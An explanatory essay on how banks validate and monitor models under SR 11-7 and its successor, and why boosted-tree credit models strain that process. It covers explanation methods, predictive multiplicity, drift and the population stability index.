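# Why bank model risk management struggles to assess machine learning

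## What is model risk management, and which models was it built for?

Model risk management is the process by which a bank lists its models, rates their risk, tests and approves them, and monitors them in use. It covers formulas that set capital and value securities, as well as machine-learning systems that help decide who gets a loan. Kurshan, Shen and Chen (2020), in *Towards Self-Regulating AI*, complain that the process has its roots in "capital analysis and asset pricing" but now has to be applied to models of a different kind. Kurshan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI*, add that some development teams avoid ethics techniques that no regulator clearly requires, because each one lengthens the review. Both papers argue from the developers' point of view, and both have J.P. Morgan researchers among their authors.

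### What a bank counts as a model

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shaped the process in the United States. Banks know it as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. By then, banks had spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and reporting lines to follow SR 11-7, according to the law firm Orrick in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

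In SR 11-7 the agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. An expert's opinion can serve as the input, so long as a number comes out. Three examples give the range:

- A capital model. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that the bank's trading positions should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. The bank uses the figure to decide how much capital to hold against those positions.
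- A pricing model. The value of a bundle of mortgages depends on how many homeowners repay early, so the model combines a forecast of early repayment with assumptions about interest rates.
- A credit score. The model takes facts about an applicant, such as debts and missed payments, and ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank picks a cutoff and lends above it.

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A wrong model might contain a coding error or rest on bad data. Misuse is easier to overlook, because the model may be fine and its calculations may show no sign of a problem. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for banks and examiners, describes a lender that scores applicants for $1 million loans with a model developed on business loans of less than $250,000.

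### What SR 11-7 asked for

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. The agencies tied it to incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need some distance from the developers and no stake in a favourable verdict, the technical skill to follow the work, and enough standing in the bank that people act on their findings.

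Validation, the formal version of this challenge, is a critical test of a model by people who did not build it. It has three parts.

- Conceptual soundness. Validators ask whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They read the developers' documentation, check that the development data resemble the bank's own customers, and change inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. The agencies expected documented evidence for all model choices, along with a comparison to alternative approaches.
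- Outcomes analysis. Validators compare predictions with what later happened. In back-testing, the main form, they use a period that the developers did not use to build the model.
- Ongoing monitoring. After approval, staff check that the inputs are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission, and that results stay near those of a benchmark such as a vendor's model. They also track overrides, the cases in which an employee sets the model's answer aside. Frequent overrides suggest that the model is missing something.

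The agencies asked banks to match their effort to a model's complexity and the damage it could do, and they accepted that a community bank with a few simple models would do much less than a large bank. A bank has to know which models it has before it can divide its effort among them, so SR 11-7 called for a firm-wide inventory that records each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year, though that review could simply confirm the earlier work.

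### One credit model, from rating to monitoring

Suppose a bank wants a new model to score credit card applications. Practice varies from bank to bank, but Kurshan, Shen and Chen describe a common order of steps. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, sets out who does what.

The card business and its developers are the first line. The business owns the model, answers for how it performs and enters it in the inventory. Its developers choose the data, build the model, run their own tests and write the documentation.

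Next the bank assigns the model a risk tier, which determines how deeply and how often staff review it. The handbook lists complexity, uncertainty and materiality among the usual grounds for the rating, and it instructed examiners to check whether banks consider how well staff can explain an AI model when rating it. A model used to decide most of a bank's card applications will normally be placed in a high tier.

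Then the file goes to the second line, the risk and compliance teams that check the work of the business. Its validators review the design, the code and the results. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes how validators reconcile the written specification with the program, probe the program's boundaries, test the outcome analyses and write up findings. If they found serious defects, the bank was expected under SR 11-7 to keep the model out of use, or to allow it only under very tight constraints, until the defects were fixed.

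Business, legal, compliance and audit staff must agree to a model as well as validators, and they may sit on separate committees. The legal review may also include a separate review by a fair lending committee. According to Kurshan and colleagues, each committee wants a final, locked version of the model, so a significant change means starting the reviews again with a new version. They say the whole process takes a year or longer in many cases.

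After approval, the model starts scoring real applicants and the bank begins monitoring it. Within weeks, the bank can compare the spread of scores among new applicants with the spread in the development data. But the most important signal is the quality of newly accepted borrowers, and the OCC observed in 1997 that this may take 18 to 24 months to show. The bank also reviews the model quarterly or yearly, depending on its tier. Internal audit, the third line, checks that the other two lines have done their jobs.

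The term "lines" comes from the OCC's handbook and from general banking usage. SR 11-7 uses the terms ownership, controls and compliance, and lets banks divide these roles in several ways.

### What is different about machine learning

In a traditional scorecard, a modeller selects a modest number of inputs and a statistical method gives each one a weight. The score is the weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

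Here each x is an input, such as the number of missed payments, and each b is its weight. A validator can check whether the sign and size of the weight on missed payments are plausible.

Machine learning leaves more of the design to the computer. Developers supply many past cases, each with its inputs and known outcome (repaid or defaulted), and a program searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The developers choose the data and the type of rule, but they don't specify in advance how to combine income and debt.

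Boosted decision trees are a common type for data of this sort. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, does the applicant use more than 80% of the available credit? Each path through the questions ends in a number. Boosting adds up many such trees. If 5% of past borrowers defaulted, the program starts by giving everybody a 5% risk, which is too low for some borrowers and too high for others. It then builds a small tree that predicts those errors and adds a fraction of the tree's correction to the starting estimate. The next tree works on the errors that remain, and so on for perhaps several hundred rounds. The result is again a sum:

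score = F₀ + η[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)]

F₀ is the starting estimate, each f is a tree, x now stands for all the inputs, and η is the fraction of each tree's correction that the program keeps, such as 0.1. The program can convert the total into a probability. Missed payments no longer have a weight of their own. Their effect depends on the applicant's other inputs and is spread across hundreds of trees.

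After training, such a model stays fixed until developers retrain it by running the same procedure on newer data. Retraining can produce quite different trees even if the code has not changed. Some methods can keep learning while in use, but Kurshan and colleagues report that banks' review rules commonly limit models to offline training.

The usual reason to retrain a model is drift, which is change over time in the input data or in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. A bank that begins advertising to students will get new kinds of applicants, and a recession can turn formerly safe borrowers into risky ones. Scorecards drift too. The OCC's 1997 bulletin gives a hypothetical example in which accounts scoring 200 at first include 60 good ones for every bad one, and later only 30. If the odds fall similarly at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly and its developers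 may still call it valid, even though the share of bad accounts at a score of 200 has roughly doubled.

In discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An example is staff overriding low scores for white applicants but not for Black applicants with the same scores. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule hurts a protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

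### Did capital models come first?

Kurshan, Shen and Chen cite no source for their claim about the origins of the process. They mention OCC regulations and two European capital laws, CRD IV and CRR, but the European laws date from 2013, after SR 11-7. The American documents show a more complicated history.

The OCC issued a bulletin on credit scoring models in 1997, 14 years before SR 11-7. These models inform lending decisions, the type of decision that now causes the argument over machine learning. The bulletin noted that lenders had first developed scoring models more than 50 years earlier. It told banks to validate them regularly, track overrides, act when performance deteriorated and comply with fair lending rules. Its appendix covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

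Three years later, the OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) set out general rules for validating all kinds of models. It lists credit scoring first among the routine uses of models, and capital allocation only among the uses that the OCC expected to grow "in the next decade". The bulletin contains most of what became the three parts of validation: an independent review of a model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of predictions with later events. The FDIC (2005) called the bulletin the primary source of formal guidance on model governance.

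The examples in the 2000 bulletin, however, give the critics' account some support, at least as a description of what the OCC had in mind when it chose them. They concern early mortgage repayment, interest-rate volatility and the rate at which customers withdraw deposits. The OCC worried that a trader could hide losses by adjusting a volatility assumption, and it recommended market prices as a check on a model's theory, but a loan applicant has no market price to check against.

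Basel II, an international agreement, then allowed large banks to calculate their required capital partly with their own models, including models of borrowers' creditworthiness. For a 2006 workshop on validating credit models, OCC staff wrote that this use "elevates the level of model risk" in rating and scoring models. The workshop's closing slides, the OCC's *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, presented the 2000 bulletin as the general framework for such work. By this point the same scoring model could serve both credit and capital purposes, so the process can't usefully be assigned to only one of them.

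The financial crisis of 2007–2009 pushed further in the same direction. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) traces current practice to the guidance that followed it. That is right about SR 11-7 but leaves out the earlier bulletins. In 2009 the Federal Reserve ran its first stress test of the largest banks to check whether each would have enough capital left after a severe recession, which banks need chains of models to estimate. In SR 11-7 the agencies listed stress testing and capital adequacy among the uses of models, named the Basel capital rules as one reason for recent modelling, and asked for more rigour where models affect capital and liquidity planning. Stress tests probably made capital models the most closely examined ones at large banks, which may be why practitioners remember the process as a capital exercise. This is an inference from the priorities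 in the guidance, and no one has measured it.

Even so, the claim that the process was designed for capital analysis is wrong if taken literally. SR 11-7 was never a capital rule. Its opening list of uses starts with "underwriting credits", and the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin that announced it, described the 2000 text as "fully consistent" with the new one.

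Kurshan and colleagues also make a narrower claim that holds up better. They write that banks designed their reviews around statistical models with clear assumptions, well-established relationships among variables and explicit programs. That description fits a value-at-risk model and a 1997 scorecard equally well. The OCC's fair lending test from that year relied on the same features. The agency said it would accept a variable as justified if it was statistically related to loan performance and had an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. An examiner can apply this test to a scorecard one input at a time. With boosted trees, the same input may help one applicant and hurt another, and it is much less clear which relationship the examiner should try to understand.

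The guidance partly allowed for models that a reviewer cannot read. Vendors often keep their code secret, but in SR 11-7 the agencies told banks to validate vendors' models anyway, relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they could not see the code. A validator can use both on a boosted model too.

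## Can a validator tell whether a machine-learning model is sound?

A validator of a traditional scorecard needs to do sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how far the output moves) only once for each input. For example, a scorecard might use logistic regression, a common method in which a weighted sum of the inputs gives the logarithm of an applicant's odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). If the coefficient on credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, is 2, then a rise in any applicant's utilisation from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the log-odds by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

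That factor is the same for every applicant. The odds of default grow 2.7 times both for an applicant whose risk rises from 5% to 12.5% and for one whose risk rises from 20% to about 40%. So the validator has one number to judge and can compare it with what the bank found in its earlier models.

In a boosted-tree model, the same rise in credit utilisation may multiply one applicant's odds of default by 1.2 and another's by 5. Perhaps the first applicant has a long, clean credit history and the second has missed two payments. Trees that split on missed payments before utilisation will raise the first applicant's predicted odds slightly and the second's much more. This difference could well be right, since a nearly full credit card is probably a worse sign in someone who is already behind. It could also be due to chance, because few past borrowers had both missed payments and high utilisation.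 The validator can compute either factor in seconds but no longer has a single figure to approve or reject.

The scorecard's advantage is somewhat smaller than the example suggests. The coefficient of 2 applies when utilisation changes and every other input stays fixed, but people who fill up their cards usually also owe more and make larger payments. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, describes the ease of interpreting linear and logistic regression as a "perception", and warns that models with many interactions are hard to interpret whatever their type.

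### Relations that nobody assumed

The test of conceptual soundness works best when the developers started with a theory. In a value-at-risk model, they might assume that daily returns follow a bell curve, and a validator can dispute that assumption. In a credit model built with boosted trees, the program may learn from past cases that utilisation matters more after a missed payment. No one assumed this pattern, and the developers may not know about it until they examine the model.

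Kurshan and colleagues find "no clear dependencies between the model parameters and the outputs" in newer models. They see this as one underlying cause of the difficulty in assessing these models, and conclude that current reviews struggle however rigorous they are.

Boosted trees are hard to understand because of their length. The score follows exactly from the trees, and the same applicant gets the same score every time, but a model with 300 trees of 16 endpoints each has 4,800 endpoints. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The paper, from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings,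 and explainable if a person can be given reasons for its output. Every interpretable model is explainable, but the reverse is not always true.

Much of the test for conceptual soundness also applies to machine learning. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) draws on more than a decade of model risk management under SR 11-7. Its list for conceptual soundness starts with checking the data for missing values, errors, inconsistent formats and outliers. It then covers the choice of inputs, the choice of method, and the settings that developers fix before training, such as the depth of the trees. People make all these choices, and a validator can object to any of them without examining the trees themselves. It is still hard to check how the model turns the inputs into a score.

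### Many models fit the same data

Even a pattern that looks sensible may be only one of many that the data support. Statisticians call a group of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it relative to a reference model f₀ that performs well enough. A model f of the chosen type belongs to the set if its error on test data is within a tolerance ε of the reference model's error:

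error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

If the reference model misclassifies 20% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 21% of them belongs to the set. The analyst chooses ε, and a larger value lets in more models. Models in the set can still disagree about individual borrowers, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Models can disagree even when they are trained on the same data with the same method. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,000 models trained on the South German Credit data, which differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. One selection rule left 121 models and a more refined rule left 6. Although the refined rule left fewer models, their decisions were less consistent for a larger number of the 200 people in the test data.

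A bank uses just one of these models. A rejected applicant could fairly object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. Validators have a related problem, because they may approve the relation between utilisation and missed payments in one model, and the next training run may not reproduce it.

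### How explanation methods work

Banks try to close the gap with methods that explain a finished model from outside. Shapley values are among the most popular. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players, and the software known as SHAP uses them to divide a prediction among inputs. The shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction f(x) and the average prediction E[f]:

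φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ = f(x) − E[f]

Suppose a model has two inputs, utilisation and missed payments, and that the average risk is 5% but one applicant's is 20%. SHAP starts from the average and fills in the applicant's values one at a time. If utilisation goes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 8%, and missed payments then raise it to 20%. If missed payments go first, they raise the risk from 5% to 9%, and utilisation then raises it to 20%. Utilisation therefore adds 3 or 11 points depending on the order, and its Shapley value is the mean, 7. Missed payments add 12 or 4 points, so their Shapley value is 8.

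The two shares add up to 15 points, as they should. But they don't show that the inputs add only 3 and 4 points separately, and that the other 8 points come from the combination. Li (2026) makes the same objection more generally in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, arguing that a single number per input can't show for whom the input matters or under what conditions.

Partial dependence describes a whole portfolio. A validator sets utilisation to 0.3 for every applicant, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this at 0.8. The average can hide differences between applicants. Suppose half the applicants in the opening example have a factor of 1.2 and half have a factor of 5. Averaging these on the log-odds scale gives a factor of √(1.2 × 5), or about 2.4. This is close to the scorecard's 2.7, so a validator who saw only the average might conclude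 that the two models treat utilisation alike. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant, a remedy that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention, would reveal the two groups.

A third method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. It makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

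### When the explanations disagree

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compares several such methods on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The SHAP variants all produced the same ten most important inputs, but only six of LIME's top inputs were among them. A validator who receives both lists may not be able to tell which one to rely on.

The two lists could both be right, because the methods measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that Shapley values must add up to the gap between a prediction and the average, while LIME coefficients are local slopes that don't have to. LIME also adds noise because it draws its altered copies at random. According to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), coefficients for the same applicant can change in size or even in sign from one run to the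 next. In the comparison of SHAP and LIME, LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

SHAP's explanations can vary from run to run. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so general-purpose versions sample some of them, although faster exact methods exist for trees. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from the German Credit dataset in which a neural network confidently rejects an applicant. Repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and decision produce substantially different explanations.

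Retraining is a separate source of disagreement, but the evidence is less alarming than some papers' titles suggest. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs, trained five types of model on them and compared each model's Shapley values with the true ones. The true average contribution of recent credit inquiries was 37.5 points, and the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. Inquiries ranked first and length of credit history second in all five models. Only delinquencies and utilisation changed places, and their true values were almost equal, at 24 and 25.

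Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. They used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost identically. Their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's 79 inputs by total Shapley value. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, but an indicator for revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

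To measure agreement overall, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of inputs, and S measures how widely the inputs' rank totals are spread. W is 1 if every model gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are random. W was 0.9775, partly because some inputs were almost certain to rank at the bottom. The lowest one, an indicator for accounts eight months behind in April, applied to 2 accounts out of 30,000. The study gives a validator much more support for relying on the top few inputs than for arguing from the middle of the list.

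Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. An importance ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose salary and bonus carry the same information. Training can produce one good model that relies more on salary and another that relies more on bonus. A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, but a stable ranking must keep the same order for both, and a complete ranking does not allow ties. No ranking can therefore have all three properties when inputs overlap in this way. The proof is only a few lines long, and they checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

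Boosting can exaggerate the difference in importance between two correlated inputs, because the input used in the first tree captures most of the signal they share and leaves little for the other. In a simplified model by Caraker and colleagues, the ratio of the two inputs' importance is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, one input looks about ten times as important as the other only because it was used first.

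In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income inputs, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for the rejection depended on which model the lender used. But on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, they found no pairs of inputs whose order of importance changed between models. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so their order stayed the same. The order can change only when inputs are both correlated and similarly important. Caraker and colleagues deliberately built such inputs into the simulation, so the 43.2% figure illustrates the problem but does not estimate how common it is at banks.

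### Why a wrong explanation matters

A lender in the United States that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons for a credit-scoring decision must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. An explanation can therefore sound reasonable and still fail to meet the requirement.

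Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their Shapley values and reporting near-equal inputs as ties. In their simulation, this made every top reason stable. But the averaged values describe the whole group of models, so a bank that scores applicants with only one of them would give reasons that come partly from the others. The remedy fits the rule much better if the bank also averages the models' scores and bases its lending decisions on that average.

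A plausible explanation can also mislead a validator. SHAP and LIME both run a model on made-up applicants, so a dishonest developer could write a model that detects such cases and scores them fairly while discriminating against real people. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* cites earlier research in which a model of this kind hid its bias. Few validators will meet such a developer, and a more ordinary danger is reading too much into an explanation. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out validation tasks. One agent looked at the most important inputs of a credit model, found them relevant to credit risk, and reported that they supported the model's conceptual soundness. But a list of importances doesn't show whether each input raises or lowers the predicted risk, so a model that treated missed payments as a good sign could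 produce the same list.

### Building models that people can read

Sudjianto and Zhang would avoid much of this by restricting the model before training. They recommend models that split into parts:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ)

The term g₀ is an overall average. Each gⱼ is a curve for one input, and each gⱼₗ is a surface for a pair of inputs. Boosted trees can take this form if no tree uses more than two inputs. The developers can then add up all the trees that use only utilisation to get one curve, and all those that use both utilisation and missed payments to get one surface. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) develops an interpretable version of XGBoost as an alternative to explaining a black box afterwards.

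With such a model, the validator in the opening example could see why the factor is 1.2 for one applicant and 5 for another. The difference would have to come from the utilisation surfaces. The validator could inspect each one and ask how many past borrowers its steepest part is based on. But twenty inputs make 190 possible pairs, so developers also have to limit the number of surfaces for someone to review them all.

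They can also add monotone constraints, which stop the predicted risk from falling when, say, missed payments rise. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) notes that fields such as finance often require them. Such a constraint puts an explicit assumption back into the model, and the validator can judge that assumption in the old way.

Some neural networks also allow exact explanations. A common type divides applicants into regions and applies one linear formula within each, so developers can extract the formula for any applicant. Sudjianto and Zhang call this local interpretability. Using this formula avoids the approximation error of SHAP or LIME, but a validator may still have to review a great many formulas.

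None of this solves the problem of equally good models. Lasso is a linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero, and its result is easy to read. When two inputs overlap, it tends to keep one and drop the other, and Caraker and colleagues put the ratio of the two inputs' importance in that case at infinity. A validator could see which input the model uses but might still have no good reason to prefer that input to the dropped one.

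Researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, a bank loses by using a simpler model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect complex models to perform better in some uses and want supervisors to acknowledge the trade-off, but they also cite the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always perform better. Li describes logistic regression and decision trees as still competitive in credit scoring. Sudjianto and Zhang say that a restricted model can offer both high performance and transparency, but their work is a practitioners' guide, not an experiment, and Sudjianto works for H2O.ai, a machine-learning software company.

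### Testing what the model does

Validators can also learn a lot about a model without understanding it. Sudjianto and Zhang advise them to split the test data into segments and find where the errors are concentrated. In their example, a model predicts well for borrowers with credit scores between 600 and 750 but fails below 500 and above 800. Validators would miss this if they looked only at a single accuracy figure, because most borrowers are in the middle.

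Other tests make small random changes to the inputs. If a few dollars of extra income turn approvals into rejections, the model has probably learned noise. Validators can also retrain the model on different samples and with different seeds, as Lin and Wang did, and treat large swings in the results as a warning. Shifting the mix of applicants gives some idea of how the model would perform under drift.

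Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend putting a margin of uncertainty around predictions. In split conformal prediction, developers hold back some past cases from training, measure the model's errors on them and choose a margin wide enough to cover a set share of those errors, such as 90%. The method works with any model. But its guarantee holds only on average across all cases, so a 90% margin could cover nearly all ordinary borrowers and far fewer of those with short credit histories.

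Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) goes further and argues that supervisors should treat outcome testing as the primary evidence of soundness. Google argues that explanations can clarify one output without establishing that the model as a whole works. Google has a commercial interest here because it sells AI to banks, but the point is fair for SHAP and LIME. However, the paper covers models that detect fraud and money laundering, and explicitly excludes consumer lending.

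Lending is a harder case for this approach because repayment results come in slowly and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A model can also pass tests on past data by relying on a pattern that holds for the wrong reason. For example, people who applied by telephone might have defaulted less often because one experienced team screened them. A model that relied on the application channel would pass every test on data from that period, then fail when the team left. A validator who saw the channel near the top of a list of the model's most important variables would at least ask why. Explanations can therefore help a validator decide what to investigate, even when they are too unstable to settle anything.

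### Comparing it with something simpler

Even if nobody can fully explain a complex model, its developers can show what the bank gains from it. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with a more complex one, to see how much accuracy the bank is giving up, and with a simpler one, to see whether the added complexity achieves anything. If an interpretable model performs about as well as a more complex one, they favour the interpretable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on challenger models, including when the inputs are very different.

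That improvement should probably be larger than the variation caused by the seed. In Lin and Wang's study, changing only the seed moved the AUROC by 0.007. A boosted model that beat a scorecard by 0.005 on those data might owe its lead to a lucky seed, so the comparison would mean little until the developers had repeated it with many seeds.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use a complex model that is clearly better but hard to explain, provided that the gap in explainability is limited and the bank adds safeguards. They mention frequent stability tests, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly if flaws appear. This is a sensible compromise, but the bank would still be using a model whose soundness nobody has fully established, and relying on safeguards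 to limit the damage if it turns out to be unsound.

### What banks say they do

The Risk Management Association (RMA, 2024), an industry body, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. About 70% said they use some form of AI or machine learning. Among respondents with such tools, 66% listed them in the model inventory, down from 90% in 2022. Only 44% said they always validate the tools, and 12% said they never do. Most (61%) said validating them is no different from validating a classic model.

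The sample is small, and RMA's summary doesn't give the number of answers to each question. If about 70 people answered the inventory question, the margin of error around 66% would be roughly 11 points either way, even for a random sample, and an industry survey is unlikely to be one. RMA partly attributes the fall from 90% to banks' changing understanding of generative AI. The question covers generative AI as well as credit models, so a bank that leaves a writing assistant out of its inventory may still validate every lending model.

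The 61% is the hardest figure to interpret. One bank might answer no because it holds every model to the same standard but chooses different tests, which is roughly what Sudjianto and Zhang recommend. Another might answer no because it applies its scorecard checklist to boosted trees. The survey can't distinguish between these two cases. It does show that many risk leaders don't see machine learning as a separate kind of validation problem, which fits poorly with the claim that the existing process is fundamentally unsuited to it. But the survey contains no evidence on whether their validators find the flaws.

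In RMA's survey, only 3% of respondents said that vendors describe the black-box parts of their products very well. When asked where vendors' documentation falls short, 70% pointed to assumptions and limitations, which are the first things a validator needs to judge conceptual soundness.

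## What happens when a model that keeps changing is approved at one point in time?

A committee approves one locked version of a credit model, and Kurshan and colleagues report that a significant change restarts the reviews. The locked version is a short table of weights for a traditional scorecard, but several hundred trees for a boosted-tree model. When developers retrain the boosted-tree model on newer data, they will get different trees.

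Whether a retrained model is still the approved model depends on what the bank thinks it approved. Retraining may change the trees in a model while the code, the list of inputs and settings such as tree depth stay the same. This is just maintenance if the approval covered the procedure for building the trees, but if it covered the trees themselves, the bank now has a model that no validator has examined. The distinction matters less with a scorecard, because a validator can compare the old and new weights in a few minutes.

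*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* gives the hypothetical example of a hedge fund whose trading model has retrained itself every month for 18 months. Nobody has looked at its weights for over a year. The fund validated the first version, but that validation may provide little information about the version now in use. Banks commonly forbid a model to train while in use, so a lender's usual problem is instead that the model stays the same while applicants and the economy change.

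### Two kinds of drift

Drift in the inputs is a change in P(x), how often each combination of inputs x occurs. Drift in the relation between inputs and outcome is a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y, such as default, for an applicant with inputs x.

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three score bands. Half are in the low-risk band, where 2% default. Another 30% are in the middle band, where 5% default, and 20% are in the high-risk band, where 15% default. If the bank lent to all of them, the overall default rate would be:

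0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.20 × 15% = 5.5%

The bank then advertises to students, and the shares move to 40%, 30% and 30%. The overall rate rises to 6.8%, but the model isn't wrong, since each band still defaults at the predicted rate. The bank may want to change its cutoff, and it has no obvious reason to retrain. (It would have one if the students had credit histories unlike any in the development data. The trees would still give them scores, but few past cases would support those scores.)

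Suppose instead that the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20% but interest rates jump, and defaults double in every band. The overall default rate rises to 11%, and every prediction is half what it should be. As in the OCC's 1997 example, the ranking is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Changing the cutoff would limit the losses, but the bank also has to retrain the model or recalibrate it, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes.

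### What the population stability index measures

To compare new applicants' scores with those in the development data, banks usually calculate the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over the score bands. By custom, banks treat a value below 0.10 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. After the advertising campaign, the three bands contribute:

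- low risk: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022
- middle: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- high risk: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041

The index is about 0.06, well below the alarm level, but the riskiest band has grown by half and the expected default rate among applicants has risen by almost a quarter. The formula does not account for how risky each band is. A move from 40/30/30 back to 50/30/20 would give the same index, even though the portfolio's risk had fallen.

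The customary thresholds are also the same regardless of the number of applicants. For small changes, the index is close to Σ (new − old)²/old, which is the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of new applicants, n. If nothing has really changed and the development sample is much larger than n, the index averages about (number of bands − 1)/n by chance. With ten bands and 100 applicants, that average is 0.09, almost enough to trigger an alarm. With three bands and 10,000 applicants, it is 0.0002. A validator should probably look into a reading of 0.06 in the second case, whatever the threshold, because it is about 300 times the average expected by chance.

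When defaults double in every band, the index is exactly zero, because each band's share is unchanged and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Using more bands or computing the index separately for each input would not help, because the formula doesn't include who defaulted. The index can detect a change in the inputs, but the bank needs data on outcomes to detect a change in how those inputs relate to default.

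### Waiting for borrowers to default

Credit outcomes take a long time to observe. Suppose developers want to predict default within 12 months and use loans made during 2023. They have to wait until the end of 2024 to learn what happened to the last of those borrowers. If building and reviewing the model takes all of 2025, it goes live in January 2026, when the newest loans in its development data are two years old. The bank can't make its first full comparison of predictions with outcomes until January 2027, when the first borrowers the model accepted have 12 months of history. By then, the newest development loans are three years old.

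Halving the time for building and review would save six months, but the bank would still spend a year before launch and a year after it waiting for borrowers to repay or default. Slow review is therefore only one reason credit models are out of date. Banks can use early signs of default, such as payments missed in the first three months, but a borrower who pays on time in those months may still default later.

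Fraud changes much faster than credit risk. Kurshan and colleagues write that tactics in person-to-person payments can change in days and cause heavy losses because the models aren't equipped for it. Thieves who find that a bank blocks large transfers to new accounts will deliberately switch to small ones, so the model itself changes the relation between payment size and fraud. But many victims notice within days or weeks, so the bank soon has new cases to train on. A year-long review does far more harm here than in credit because the bank has fresh outcomes it can't use.

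According to Kurshan and colleagues, banks monitor many AI models not much more often than the minimum of once a year. Drawing on interviews at the Dutch bank ING, Haakman, Cruz and colleagues found in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020) that standard descriptions of machine-learning development neglect monitoring.

### How much accuracy does a frozen model lose?

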